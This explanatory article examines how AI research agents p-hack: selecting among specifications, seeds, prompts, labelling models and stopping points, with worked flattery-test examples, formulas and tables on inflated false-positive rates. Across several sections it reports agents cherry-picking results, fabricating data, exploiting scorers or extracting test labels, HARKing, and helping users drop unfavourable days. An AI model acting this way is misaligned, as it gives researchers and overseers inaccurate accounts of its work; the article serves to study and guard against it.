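# Automated p-hacking by AI research agents

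## What does it mean for a research agent to p-hack?

P-hacking, an old problem in statistics, means trying analyses until one reaches statistical significance and then reporting it as if it were the only one tried. Automated p-hacking is p-hacking by a research agent, a language model that plans, runs and reports experiments or analyses in a loop, using tools such as a code editor or a literature search. An agent can finish in an afternoon a search that might take a human analyst weeks, and it can p-hack without being told to cheat or intending to deceive.

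Machines that do research in cycles are older than language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces them back to Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran experiments to choose between them and revised them based on the results. Most of today's research agents work on computers instead of in laboratories, and empirical researchers have adopted them quickly. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents, which write and run their own analysis code.

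### P-values and false positives

Suppose somebody suspects that a coin is biased and tosses it 20 times. The null hypothesis is that there is no effect, which here means that the coin is fair. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting data at least as extreme as the data observed. Fifteen heads gives a p-value of about 0.04, because a fair coin lands on the same side 15 or more times in roughly 4% of such experiments. Fourteen heads gives about 0.12. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so 15 heads would count as evidence of bias and 14 would not.

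The threshold limits the false-positive rate, which is how often a procedure declares an effect when there is none, such as calling a fair coin biased. When the null hypothesis is true and the test is well calibrated, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so one in twenty falls below 0.05 by chance. People very often mistake this 5% for the probability that the null hypothesis is true, or that a given finding is a fluke. In *I didn’t say that! Part 2*, Gelman (2014) acknowledges that a reader had spotted this mistake in the second sentence of the magazine version of his own article on misleading p-values.

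Patra and Jha (2026) point out in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* that the 5% holds only under a fixed plan, with the sample size set beforehand, no unplanned looks at the data, the analysis chosen in advance and complete reporting. If the coin-tosser would have kept tossing after 14 heads, or would have dismissed the first few tosses as practice, then 15 heads no longer carries a 4% risk of error, even if the tosser never needed to do either.

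### An agent and a method that does nothing

Language models tend to flatter users by agreeing with their mistaken opinions or praising weak work, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to show that their new training method reduces sycophancy, but the method actually does nothing. The agent trains one copy of a small model with the method and one without it, asks each copy 200 questions and counts the sycophantic answers. Both copies have a true sycophancy rate of 40%, but the counts will usually differ by chance. A gap of about ten percentage points or more, in either direction, will appear in about one comparison in twenty, and half of those gaps will favour the method. A single comparison planned in advance would therefore give the researcher the wanted result about one time in forty.

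The request is realistic. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on agents it had set to reduce ten such faults in language models, including sycophancy. In one run, on deception, the agent submitted more than 150 attempts.

An agent seldom stops at a single comparison, because it works in a loop. It proposes an analysis or an experiment, sees the result, keeps or discards it, and then proposes something else. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, built a simple version of this loop, which the explainer *karpathy/autoresearch* describes. The agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and checks the score. It keeps the edit if the score improved and reverts it if not, and it repeats this about a hundred times in a night. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers (AARs), agents that propose and test ways of making models behave as intended, had a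 similar setup in which each could send an idea to a remote server and get back a score.

The agent uses results to decide which attempts to keep and what to try next. In the flattery example, the first attempt might show a negligible gap of two points. The agent rewords the instructions to the model, and the gap turns slightly the wrong way. It retrains, changes the questions, and retrains again. On the ninth attempt, the copy trained with the method flatters on 35% of questions and the other copy on 46%, which gives a p-value of about 0.025, and the agent writes up only that attempt. Every number in the report is correct, but readers will assume that luck produces such a gap one time in forty, when the relevant figure is how often luck produces one at least once in nine attempts.

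Keeping the best attempt is ordinary engineering, and Karpathy's loop can find real improvements that way. It becomes a problem when the score used to choose the best attempt is also used as evidence that the attempt is an improvement.

The agent in the example has at least five things to vary.

| What varies | In the flattery example |
|---|---|
| Specification: one complete set of analysis choices (data, exclusions, variables, model and test) | Leave out the questions about politics; count half-hearted agreement as flattery, or not |
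| Seed: the number that fixes the random choices in a training or evaluation run | Train again with the same method from another random start |
| Prompt | Reword the instruction that precedes each question |
| Evaluation set | Switch to another published collection of flattery questions |
| Stopping point | Add 50 questions while the gap is small, and finish when it is wide enough |

These choices multiply, so ten prompts, five seeds and four sets of questions allow 200 attempts before the agent makes any statistical choices. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, openly ran such a search to see how far these choices could change a finding. The experiment tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to drift towards a number one has just seen. Across 2,430 specifications, which varied the model, system prompt, question wording, handling of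 outliers and other choices, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have selected specifications to support almost any conclusion, including one that held across three models and so appeared robust.

### From undisclosed flexibility to forking paths

Psychologists worked out most of this for human analysts. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed that undisclosed flexibility in collecting and analysing data pushes the false-positive rate far above its nominal 5%. They called the choices involved "researcher degrees of freedom", which include whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare and which control variables to use. Many of these choices have no right answer. In some 30 articles, they found that researchers measuring reaction times had excluded responses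 as "too slow" if they were more than two standard deviations above the mean, more than three, or over a fixed limit of anywhere from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Any of these rules is defensible, so an analyst can settle, in good faith, on the one that gives the hoped-for answer.

Simmons and colleagues demonstrated p-hacking with real people and legitimate statistics. Twenty undergraduates listened either to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or to an instrumental tune, and then gave their birth dates and their fathers' ages. After an adjustment for the father's age, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040), an impossible effect because a song cannot change a birth date. In simulations, the false-positive rate reached about 61% when an analyst used four common freedoms together. Simmons and colleagues attributed the problem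 to ambiguity about the right choice combined with the wish for a significant result, rather than to malice.

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that the problem with p-hacking can arise even when the analyst doesn't search for a significant result. An honest analyst may run only one test, but the details of that test depend on the data. Had the data come out differently, the analyst would have run another test that seemed just as reasonable. One example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics test when its questions concern health care or the military. A pattern among men only would fit the theory, since men might be more ideological, but so would a pattern among women only, since women might be more sensitive to context. The analyst sees only one data set, and so never notices the tests they would have run on different data.

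Write *y* for the data and φ for the analysis choices. A test planned in advance is T(*y*; φ), where φ is fixed before anyone sees *y*. An honest analyst on a forking path runs one test but lets the data shape the choices, and so computes T(*y*; φ(*y*)). Someone who is fishing computes many tests and reports the best. Only the planned test keeps its 5% error rate. Researchers who hear that their p-values are unreliable tend to think they are being accused of fishing, answer truthfully that they ran one test, and conclude that it was as good as a planned one. Gelman and Loken came to regret the terms "fishing" and "p-hacking" for this reason.

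Gelman and Loken defend faulting a study for analyses that nobody ran. They argue that a p-value is already a statement about data that never occurred, so anyone who relies on one has accepted that kind of reasoning. Some researchers insist that they would have done the same analysis whatever the data. Gelman and Loken ask why, in that case, they did not register the plan, and point to two studies of the menstrual cycle published in the same journal in the same year. One compared days 6 to 14 with all other days, and the other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Gelman and Loken have more sympathy for the reply that a paper ought to report whatever turned up. That reply justifies reporting the finding, but not its p-value. They also say that the forking paths do little harm when effects and samples are large and measurement is precise.

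Gunsilius and colleagues extend the argument to agents with a small calculation showing that one analysis is enough to inflate the false-positive rate. In their example, an agent can choose between two analyses but will report only one, and there is no effect to find. The agent chooses the first analysis with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is that analysis's p-value, so it is more likely to choose it when the data make it look promising. Among the runs in which the agent reports the first analysis, the share with a p-value below *u* is 2*u* − *u*². At the 5% threshold that is 9.75%, nearly double the nominal rate and exactly what the agent would get by running two independent tests and reporting the one with the lower p-value.

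Whether an agent has p-hacked does not depend on its intent. Strictly speaking, an agent that follows a single forking path has not p-hacked, because it tried nothing else. An agent that tries many tests, metrics or seeds and reports the one that clears the threshold has p-hacked "whether or not it represents the act to itself" (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous Research Agents*).

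### Fabricated results and broken scorers

An agent can reach a false conclusion in ways other than p-hacking, such as fabricating data, and these call for different checks. *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026), a benchmark covering 18 types of research misconduct, lists data fabrication and p-hacking separately. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) describes a typical case of fabrication, in which an agent fills in missing values without disclosing it and reports conclusions as if the data were complete. In the flattery example, the agent would be fabricating data if it recorded a rate of 29% for a training run that had crashed.

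An agent can also exploit the scorer. Suppose a program counts flattering answers by searching for the phrase "you're right". An agent that trains the model to avoid the phrase but still agree with the user will get an excellent score. Anthropic described a cruder version, in which an agent extracted the test labels from a remote server. Researchers usually call this reward hacking, but they define it differently. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) looked for reward hacking in the sense of hiding or misrepresenting experiments to support a more compelling conclusion, which overlaps with selective reporting. Anthropic listed both cherry-picking results and stealing the labels as cheating. One study's rate of "cheating" may therefore include behavior that another study leaves out.

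HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) is more closely related to p-hacking. In *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, Ashton (2026) distinguishes HARKing, which concerns what the analyst claimed, from p-hacking, which concerns what the analyst ran. The agent would be HARKing if it noticed that the method happened to shorten the model's answers and wrote that shorter answers had been the aim from the start.

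Rerunning the code exposes a fabricated number, because the rerun does not reproduce it. Reading a sample of the model's answers exposes a broken scorer. A p-hacked result passes both checks, because the same specification, data and seed give the same p-value again, and the answers that the program counted as honest really are honest. Exposing it requires either a held-out set, meaning data that played no part in the search, or the search log, which records every attempt, including the failures.

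P-hacking by agents has already come up at companies that test product changes on randomly chosen groups of users. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes employees who asked an agent whether any seven-day period gave a significant result, or whether there might be a valid reason to remove a particular date. In a number of sessions the agent went along and recommended dropping the readings from unfavourable days, without making up any data.

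### What changes when the searcher is a machine

Trying another analysis now takes far less time and money. Ashton estimates that a new specification takes seconds where it used to take hours, and a complete agent analysis in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) cost about $1.68. Vaccaro explains why this matters more in some fields than in others. Experiments on people leave the analyst many choices, but the expense of recruiting participants limits the search. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but the test set and metric are fixed. Experiments on language models, like the flattery test, are cheap and can be varied almost endlessly.

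Feedback is also fast, and the conversational format hides the selection. Ashton observes that each new specification in a conversation with an AI system feels like a step closer to the right answer, when it is really another draw from the set of possible results. The system may also have no memory of earlier conversations, so it gives no warning that the current model is the fourteenth one tried.

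The third change could help the reader, because a computer can store every step an agent takes. Miao and colleagues had their agents fit ten specifications in each of ten rounds and then choose one of the hundred to report. The code, result and rationale for each specification are on file, a record that studies of human analysts almost never have. But somebody has to decide to keep such a record. Ashton finds that AI-assisted analysis leaves no audit trail by default. Of the 24 working research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the seeds or execution traces that a reader would need to reproduce a run.

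An agent can also be rerun to see which analysis it would have chosen with different data, which a log of a human analyst's work can't show. Gelman and Loken had to guess what a researcher would have done. Gunsilius and colleagues reset the agent, give it the same prompt and a different sample of the data, and see whether it chooses the same analysis. This test covers only the agent's part in the selection. If a researcher reads a disappointing result and rewrites the prompt, rerunning the agent doesn't show whether the researcher would have done the same with other data.

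## How much do repeated attempts inflate a result?

In the flattery example, a single planned comparison gives the wanted result one time in forty, but the agent made nine attempts. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all nine fail is 0.975^9, or about 80%, so the agent gets the wanted result about one time in five. With 28 attempts, it is more likely than not to get it.

For tests that count a gap in either direction, at the usual 5% each, the chance that *k* independent tests produce at least one false positive is

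1 − (1 − 0.05)^*k*

If an agent runs k independent tests at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^k. This is 23% for 5 tests, 40% for 10, 64% for 20 and 99.4% for 100. The formula assumes that no real effect exists and that each test would have a 5% false positive rate if it were the only one run.

The inflation is nearly as large when an agent picks the best result only most of the time. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a selector with six independent outcomes and no real effects. It reported the outcome with the lowest p-value 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. By their formula, its false-positive rate is 22%, compared with 26% for a selector that always reports the lowest p-value.

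### Tests that share their data

An agent's tests are rarely independent of one another. Suppose that the copy trained with the method gave, by luck, few flattering answers to the 200 questions. If the agent then drops the questions about politics, or stops counting half-hearted agreement as flattery, it is still analyzing mostly the same answers, so the gap will probably survive. In experiments on people, too, several outcomes measured on the same participants tend to be correlated.

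*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* gives the general formula for the chance of at least one false positive, 1 − P(Z₁ ≤ *c*, …, Z*ₖ* ≤ *c*), where the Zs are the test statistics and *c* is the cutoff for significance. If the tests are independent, the joint probability is the product of the individual probabilities, which gives the formula above. If they are positively correlated, the joint probability is larger than that product, so the chance of a false positive is smaller. The table gives that chance for two-sided tests when every pair of test statistics has the same correlation.

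| Number of tests | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 18% | 13% |
| 10 | 40% | 29% | 17% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 78% | 36% |

Correlation between tests doesn't change the average number of false positives, which is 0.5 for ten tests at the 5% level, but it makes them more likely to occur together. When ten tests produce at least one false positive, they produce about three on average if the correlation is 0.8, compared with 1.25 if the tests are independent. A reader may well mistake three agreeing results for a sign of robustness.

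Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, simulated 12 p-hacking strategies and found the same pattern. Choosing among ten uncorrelated outcomes gave a false-positive rate of roughly 40%, which fell as the correlation rose. Larger samples did not lower this rate, at least between 30 and 300 people per group, because a test has the same 5% error rate at any sample size. They assumed that researchers do not automate p-hacking, for instance by looping through control variables with a script, and chose amounts of p-hacking they considered plausible on that basis. That assumption does not hold for research agents, so the simulated rates are a better guide to human p-hacking, and agents could exceed them.

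Simmons and colleagues drew 15,000 random samples with no effect, starting from 20 observations per group, and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant. This happened 61% of the time with four freedoms combined. The simulations also show what each freedom contributes.

| What the analyst may do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Test two outcomes (correlation 0.5) and their average | 9.5% |
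| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and compare any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| The first two together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

None of these freedoms raises the false-positive rate above 13% on its own, which may be why they seem harmless to people who use them. Combining them in every way gives 72 analyses. If those were independent, at least one would give a false positive 97.5% of the time. The simulated rate was 60.7%, about what 18 independent tests would give. Even at a stricter threshold of p < 0.01, using all four freedoms gave a false positive in 21.5% of samples. The second row is an example of optional stopping, which can inflate the rate much more when the analyst checks the data more often.

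Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and 18 outcome measures (nine, each at two dates), none of which the programme affected. They gave the data to an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna and asked it for a "compelling, defensible finding". It reported a significant finding in 97 of 99 simulated datasets. By the same conversion, 18 independent tests would produce a significant result in only 60% of datasets, and it would take about 76 to match the agent. The agent could also choose the subgroup and the regression, which would account for the difference. The individual tests were sound, since analyses that the agent had chosen in trials of this kind came out significant only 4.1 to 5.9% of the time on fresh data with no effect.

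### The best of many seeds

Machine-learning reports often compare scores without giving a p-value. In those reports, the equivalent of p-hacking is training with several seeds and reporting the best score. How much this inflates the result depends on how much scores vary between seeds and how many seeds the agent tries.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected value of the best of *k* is

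E(*k*) = *k* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*k*−1) d*x*

standard deviations above the mean, where φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ the probability of falling below *x*. In words, one of the *k* draws lands at *x* and the other *k* − 1 land below it. The result is about 1.16 standard deviations for 5 draws, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100. It grows slowly, so an agent gets most of the benefit from its first few seeds.

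Suppose the flattery agent now uses a much larger fixed set of questions, which reduces the standard deviation of the flattery rate across retraining seeds to 0.5 percentage points. Even though the method still does nothing, the best of 10 seeds will beat the baseline's mean by about 0.77 points on average, and the best of 100 by about 1.25. If the agent trains the baseline only once, the best of its ten runs will beat it ten times out of eleven, since all eleven runs are equally likely to come first. The advantage disappears, on average, if the agent also trains the baseline with ten seeds and reports the best one.

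Real models show this pattern. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured the effect on 1,965 datasets using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. For random forests, which make random choices during training, reporting the best seed added 0.012 to AUC with 5 seeds and 0.026 with 100. The second gain is 2.17 times the first, and the normal-distribution calculation predicts 2.16. Reporting the best seed added nothing for logistic regression, which gives the same model whatever the seed.

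Picking the best of several seeds inflates a result much less on large datasets. In a separate experiment, Roth found that the best of ten seeds gained 0.137 on samples of 50 rows but only 0.005 on samples of 10,000, where the scores hardly vary. Picking the best of several model configurations on the test data still gained 0.039 at 10,000 rows. Roth attributes this remaining gain to real differences in quality between the configurations. More data therefore protects against lucky seeds, but a chosen configuration still needs to be checked on other data.

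Reporting several seeds does not prevent inflation if the agent chooses which ones to report. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) calls this "seed hacking". It simulates a researcher who draws 10 training runs at random from 500 runs of the same method, reports the best three as the "proposed method" and compares them with three random runs as the "baseline". If scores are normally distributed, the average of the best three of ten lies about 1.07 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.53 points in the flattery example. The report would show an average over three seeds, as good practice recommends, and the three scores would probably be close together, making the method look stable too.

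### Why the winner shrinks on a rerun

A score depends partly on the quality of the method and partly on luck, so choosing the highest score favours both good methods and lucky runs. When the agent reruns the chosen method with a new seed, the quality is the same but the new run's luck is zero on average, so the score tends to fall. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

How far the winner's score falls on a rerun depends on what the agent was choosing between. Let τ² be the variance in true quality among the candidates and σ² the variance due to luck. If both are normally distributed, the winner keeps on average a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of its lead over the average candidate. Ten seeds of one method don't differ in true quality, so τ is zero and the whole lead disappears. If the agent tries 100 prompts whose true quality varies as much as luck does, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points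 each, the best will seem to lead the average by about 1.8 points, but only about 0.9 of that is real and will remain on a rerun.

*Auto-FL-Research* (Roth, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a project at Nvidia, shows both outcomes. Its agent worked on federated learning, in which several institutions, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. The agent could change the training code and the model within fixed limits. It tried 100 candidates for each of 11 tasks and saw the same score that went into the log. Afterwards the researchers reran the chosen configurations and the baselines with five random seeds each.

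On a task predicting the survival of breast cancer patients, the best run of the campaign scored 0.8426 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over five seeds, the same configuration averaged 0.808, with a standard deviation of 0.025, and the baseline averaged 0.807, so the apparent lead shrank from about 0.036 to 0.001. Luck alone could explain the original lead, since with that standard deviation the best of 100 identical runs would typically score about 0.06 above their average. A gain on a set of face photographs also vanished, where the winner scored 0.924 and the baseline 0.925.

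The other nine gains held up when rerun. On a brain-imaging task, the baseline scored 0.791 and the agent's configuration scored 0.9895. The five seeds all scored between 0.989 and 0.990, so variation between seeds was too small to explain the gap. On a task involving tissue slides, rerunning changed which candidate looked best. The winner of one sweep had scored 0.834 on a single seed but averaged 0.738 over five, while another candidate from the control runs averaged 0.794. Both averages were far above the baseline of 0.586, so the search had made real progress, but relying on a single seed had led to the wrong choice of candidate.

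Rerunning a configuration with new seeds tests only whether its gain came from luck in training. A configuration that suits the particular cases in the evaluation data will suit them at every seed. Roth and colleagues therefore repeated the selection on two tasks, using part of the evaluation data to pick a winner and the rest to score it. The winner on a heart disease task was a false positive, even though the gain from the main campaign on that task had held up over five seeds. The winner on a handwriting task kept a gain of 0.030.

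The shrinkage is harder to predict in any one case. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compares random search with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that concentrates on regions that have scored well, for finding reward formulas that help a program learn. Each method scored candidates on three seeds per task, then rescored its three finalists on ten fresh seeds. The CMA-ES finalists all fell, by 0.096 to 0.179, as the winner's curse would suggest, but the random-search finalists all rose, by 0.022 to 0.108. The paper calls its winner's-curse reading post hoc and says that the fresh seeds may simply have been easier or harder. Six finalists are too few to decide between these explanations.

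An idea's score also depends on luck in the coding, because two programmers, or two runs of one agent, can implement the same idea differently. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) kept each idea's description fixed, had agents write fresh programs for it, and compared these with the program that had won the selection. Across 31 classification tasks, the selected program beat the fresh ones by 0.38 points of accuracy in one setting and 0.45 in another, with wide intervals (0.08 to 0.82 and 0.05 to 1.12). Among programs that followed the description faithfully, the advantage in the second setting was 0.33, but it fell to 0.01 when one task was left out. The advantage is therefore probably real on some tasks and negligible on most. Where it exists, an agent that credits its idea with the score of its best program overstates how good the idea is.

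Some research agents now rerun their best candidates automatically. The system in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which works on spacecraft control problems, reruns its top few candidates on seeds not used in the search. It reports the mean over these new seeds as the headline result and promotes a candidate only if its mean beats the baseline by at least two units of noise. Choosing the best of the rerun means is still a form of selection, but a much milder one, because each mean averages over several seeds.

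### Changing the prompt or the model that labels the data

Many studies use a language model as a measuring instrument. A political scientist might use one to label thousands of tweets by ideology and then test whether two groups of authors differ. The flattery agent could likewise ask a model to judge whether each answer flatters the user. It could then change the judge while keeping the same answers and statistical test.

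Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much the choice of model and prompt affects a study's conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets that already had human labels, and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, on the human labels and on the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They call it "LLM hacking" when the model's labels lead to a different conclusion from the human labels.

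The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest for about half. These figures cover more than false positives, because they give equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and those where they did not. For GPT-4o, the model with the lowest overall risk, 26% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels came out significant, and 32% of those with a difference did not. A researcher who picked one reasonable model and prompt at random, without searching for a particular result, would have faced these error rates.

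Trying many combinations of model and prompt makes false results much more likely. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination gave a significant result. A researcher who used only the seven best models, a choice a reviewer would probably accept, could still have found a significant result for 69.7% of them. For 68.3% of the real differences, some combination gave a significant result in the opposite direction.

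Baumann and colleagues distinguish this from p-hacking because it changes the data before the analysis begins, though a study can suffer from both. Ordinary p-hacking runs many tests that each have a 5% error rate. Here a single test can have an error rate of 26%, because a model may mislabel one group's texts more often than the other's, creating a difference in the labels that the test correctly detects. Labelling more texts makes this false difference more statistically significant.

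The figures probably overstate the problem for a careful researcher today. Baumann and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth, but a result just short of significance in those labels may reflect a real effect. Disagreements were most common near the significance threshold, where the false-positive rate approached 70%. The models are also old, with GPT-4o the strongest, and error rates fell with model size, though by less among the larger models.

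More recent models have not removed the problem. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. They used tasks with known answers, such as estimating how many peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were public, were written by AI. In about 73% of cases, a combination that produced a false effect on one model did not do so on the next model released. In a test that they registered before the next model existed, six of seven such combinations produced no false effect on it.

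This is the winner's curse again, with a new model in place of a new seed. But Thomas and colleagues set a low threshold for a false effect. In their other task, a model judged from food diaries which of two days was lower in calories, and they counted an effect if at least 53% of its answers went in the wanted direction. A model guessing at random on their 100 pairs would reach 53% about three times in ten, so some of the effects that vanished on the next model may have been noise.

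## What happens when the agent decides when to stop?

An agent can inflate a result by choosing when to stop, even if its prompt, seed and specification stay the same. Optional stopping means looking at the results so far before deciding whether to collect more data or run more trials. It looks harmless because more data normally makes a study better.

### Testing after every batch

Suppose the method still does nothing, and the flattery agent fixes everything in advance except the number of questions. It asks each copy of the model 50 questions and tests the gap. If p is below 0.05, it stops and reports a finding. Otherwise it asks 50 more, tests all 100 together, and continues in the same way.

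The first test gives a false positive 5% of the time, and otherwise the agent gets a second test. About 3% of all runs fail the first test and pass the second, which brings the false-positive rate to 8%. The second test adds less than five points because half of its data comes from the first test, which showed no significant gap. A third test takes the rate to 11%, and each later test adds a little less than the one before.

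Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked on this problem in 1969. McPherson published a simpler approach in 1974, with a rate of nearly 20% for ten tests, according to the James Lind Library. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the rates in the middle column below, for tests at equal intervals on accumulating data. The last column shows the rates for independent tests, from the formula in the previous section.

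| Number of tests at p < 0.05 | Accumulating data | Independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 53% | almost 100% |

Simulations agree with these figures. Patra and Jha found false positives in 37.6% of simulated studies with 100 looks at the data.

With no limit on the number of tests, the false positive rate tends to 100%. Suppose the agent tests after 100 answers, then after 10,000, then after a million. The data from one test make up only 1% of the data in the next, so the tests are almost independent, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. An agent that keeps testing will eventually get one, and extra tests in between can't delay it.

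The law of the iterated logarithm, which *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) applies to searches for new particles, shows how slowly this happens. If there is no effect, the gap after *n* observations, measured in standard errors, keeps reaching values close to √(2 ln ln *n*), which grows without limit and so passes any fixed threshold. It passes 1.96, the threshold for p < 0.05, at about 900 observations, but it passes 3, a common threshold in particle physics, only at about 10³⁹. The statistician I. J. Good, whom the paper quotes, considered the problem theoretical because the iterated logarithm grows with "fabulous slowness". His view is fair at three standard errors, but at the 5% threshold more than a third of runs reach p < 0.05 within 100 tests.

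Pocock was writing about cancer trials, whose organisers did much the same as the agent. Of the 40 trials he surveyed, 33 had analysed results while the trial was in progress, and 22 of the 38 for which he had an answer had no stopping rule. His remedy is to lower the threshold for each test to 0.0158 for five tests, 0.0106 for ten and 0.0075 for twenty. He illustrated it with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, treating the data as if the organisers had planned five tests. The last test gave a p-value of about 0.04, which would have been significant in a single planned test but was above the 0.0158 threshold. Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

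The remedy works only if somebody fixes the maximum number of tests in advance. An agent told to keep working until the researcher comes back has no such maximum.

### Stopping on success and continuing on failure

An agent inflates its error rate when it stops at the first significant result but keeps testing after a nonsignificant one. If the third test gives p = 0.04, the agent stops, and nobody learns that p would have drifted back to 0.30 by the tenth. Looking at the data repeatedly does not inflate the rate by itself, since an agent that tested ten times but always reported the tenth test would keep its 5% rate.

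With ten tests, 19% of runs reach significance at some point, but only 5% are significant at the tenth test. About three-quarters of the false positives would therefore have disappeared if the agent had collected all the data.

People also follow this rule. According to *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N*, researchers often regard adding participants after a disappointing result as a legitimate way to increase power, the probability of detecting an effect that exists. They are partly right, since according to *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, peeking raises both power and the false-positive rate.

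### Adding data or changing the test

An agent rarely just adds data to a fixed test. After a failure, it may ask 50 more questions, reword the prompt or change what counts as flattery. Each looks like one more iteration in a log, but they affect the error rate differently.

When the agent adds data to a fixed test, every earlier answer stays in the calculation, so new answers have to outweigh the old ones. That is why ten tests give a false-positive rate of 19%, not the 40% that ten independent tests would give. The reported gap also shrinks as the data grow, because the gap needed for significance falls from about 19 points with 50 questions per copy to about two with 5,000. A reader can see that a two-point improvement is small.

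When the agent rewords the prompt and collects new answers, the calculation no longer includes the earlier failure. The next test has a new 5% chance of a false positive, and if it succeeds, the reported gap will be as large as a small study requires for significance.

*Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (2020) models a researcher who runs one study after another in this way. The researcher stops at the first significant result and otherwise goes on until a deadline intervenes. Let *S* be the false-positive rate of a single test and γ the probability of finishing the next study before the deadline. The probability that the reported result is significant when there is no effect is then

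*S* / (1 − γ(1 − *S*))

With *S* at 5%, this is 21% if γ is 0.8, 51% if γ is 0.95 and 84% if γ is 0.99. A person who needs months to run a study may have a modest γ, but for an agent that needs minutes, γ is probably close to 1.

Agents often combine repeated tests on accumulating data with independent tests. Suppose the flattery agent tries three prompts, collects fresh answers for each and tests up to five times per prompt. Each prompt has a 14% chance of a false positive, so the chance of at least one is more than a third. A reader could not work this out from a log that recorded only "15 tests", since 15 tests on accumulating data give a false positive rate between 19% and 25%, and 15 independent tests give 54%.

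### Does the stopping rule change the evidence?

Statisticians have disagreed for more than sixty years about whether the stopping rule matters once the data are in. Suppose two people each toss a coin 20 times and get the same sequence, with 15 heads. One had planned 20 tosses. The other had planned to toss until the fifth tail, which came on the twentieth toss. For a fair coin, the probability of at least 15 heads in 20 tosses is 2.1%, and the probability of needing at least 20 tosses to get five tails is 1.0%. The same tosses therefore give different one-sided p-values.

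Bayesian statisticians object to this. They measure evidence by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under the alternative hypothesis divided by their probability under the null. If the alternative is a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the Bayes factor is 0.75¹⁵ × 0.25⁵ / 0.5²⁰, or about 14, for both experimenters. The stopping rule cancels out because the tosses determine whether the experimenter stops, so the probability of stopping there, given those tosses, is 1 under both hypotheses. Edwards, Lindman and Savage concluded in 1963 that a researcher may "collect data until a point has been proven or disproven". *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) quotes and examines this passage.

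Mayo (2025), in *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)*, gives the frequentist reply. Edwards, Lindman and Savage themselves accepted that a researcher who tests repeatedly at a fixed threshold will eventually reject a true null hypothesis with probability 1. Mayo argues that a method that is sure to find an effect whether or not one exists has not tested anything, and that the Bayes factor misses this because it compares how well two hypotheses fit the data without accounting for how often the method would produce such a fit by chance.

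Some Bayesians answer that the frequentist view leads to absurdities. Berger and Wolpert argued in the 1980s that a frequentist would have to consider what the researcher might have done after a disappointing result, down to the chance of winning a grant to collect more data. Mayo rejects this. If a researcher planned and collected 100 observations and got p = 0.02, that p-value is valid even if a worse result would have tempted them to cheat. The temptation might justify a closer audit, but it does not change the evidence.

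A commenter on Mayo's post objected that computing a p-value requires assuming what the researcher would have done with other data. This objection is weak when the researcher followed a written plan and stronger when an agent had no plan, although rerunning the agent on other data, as Gunsilius and colleagues did, can show what it would have done.

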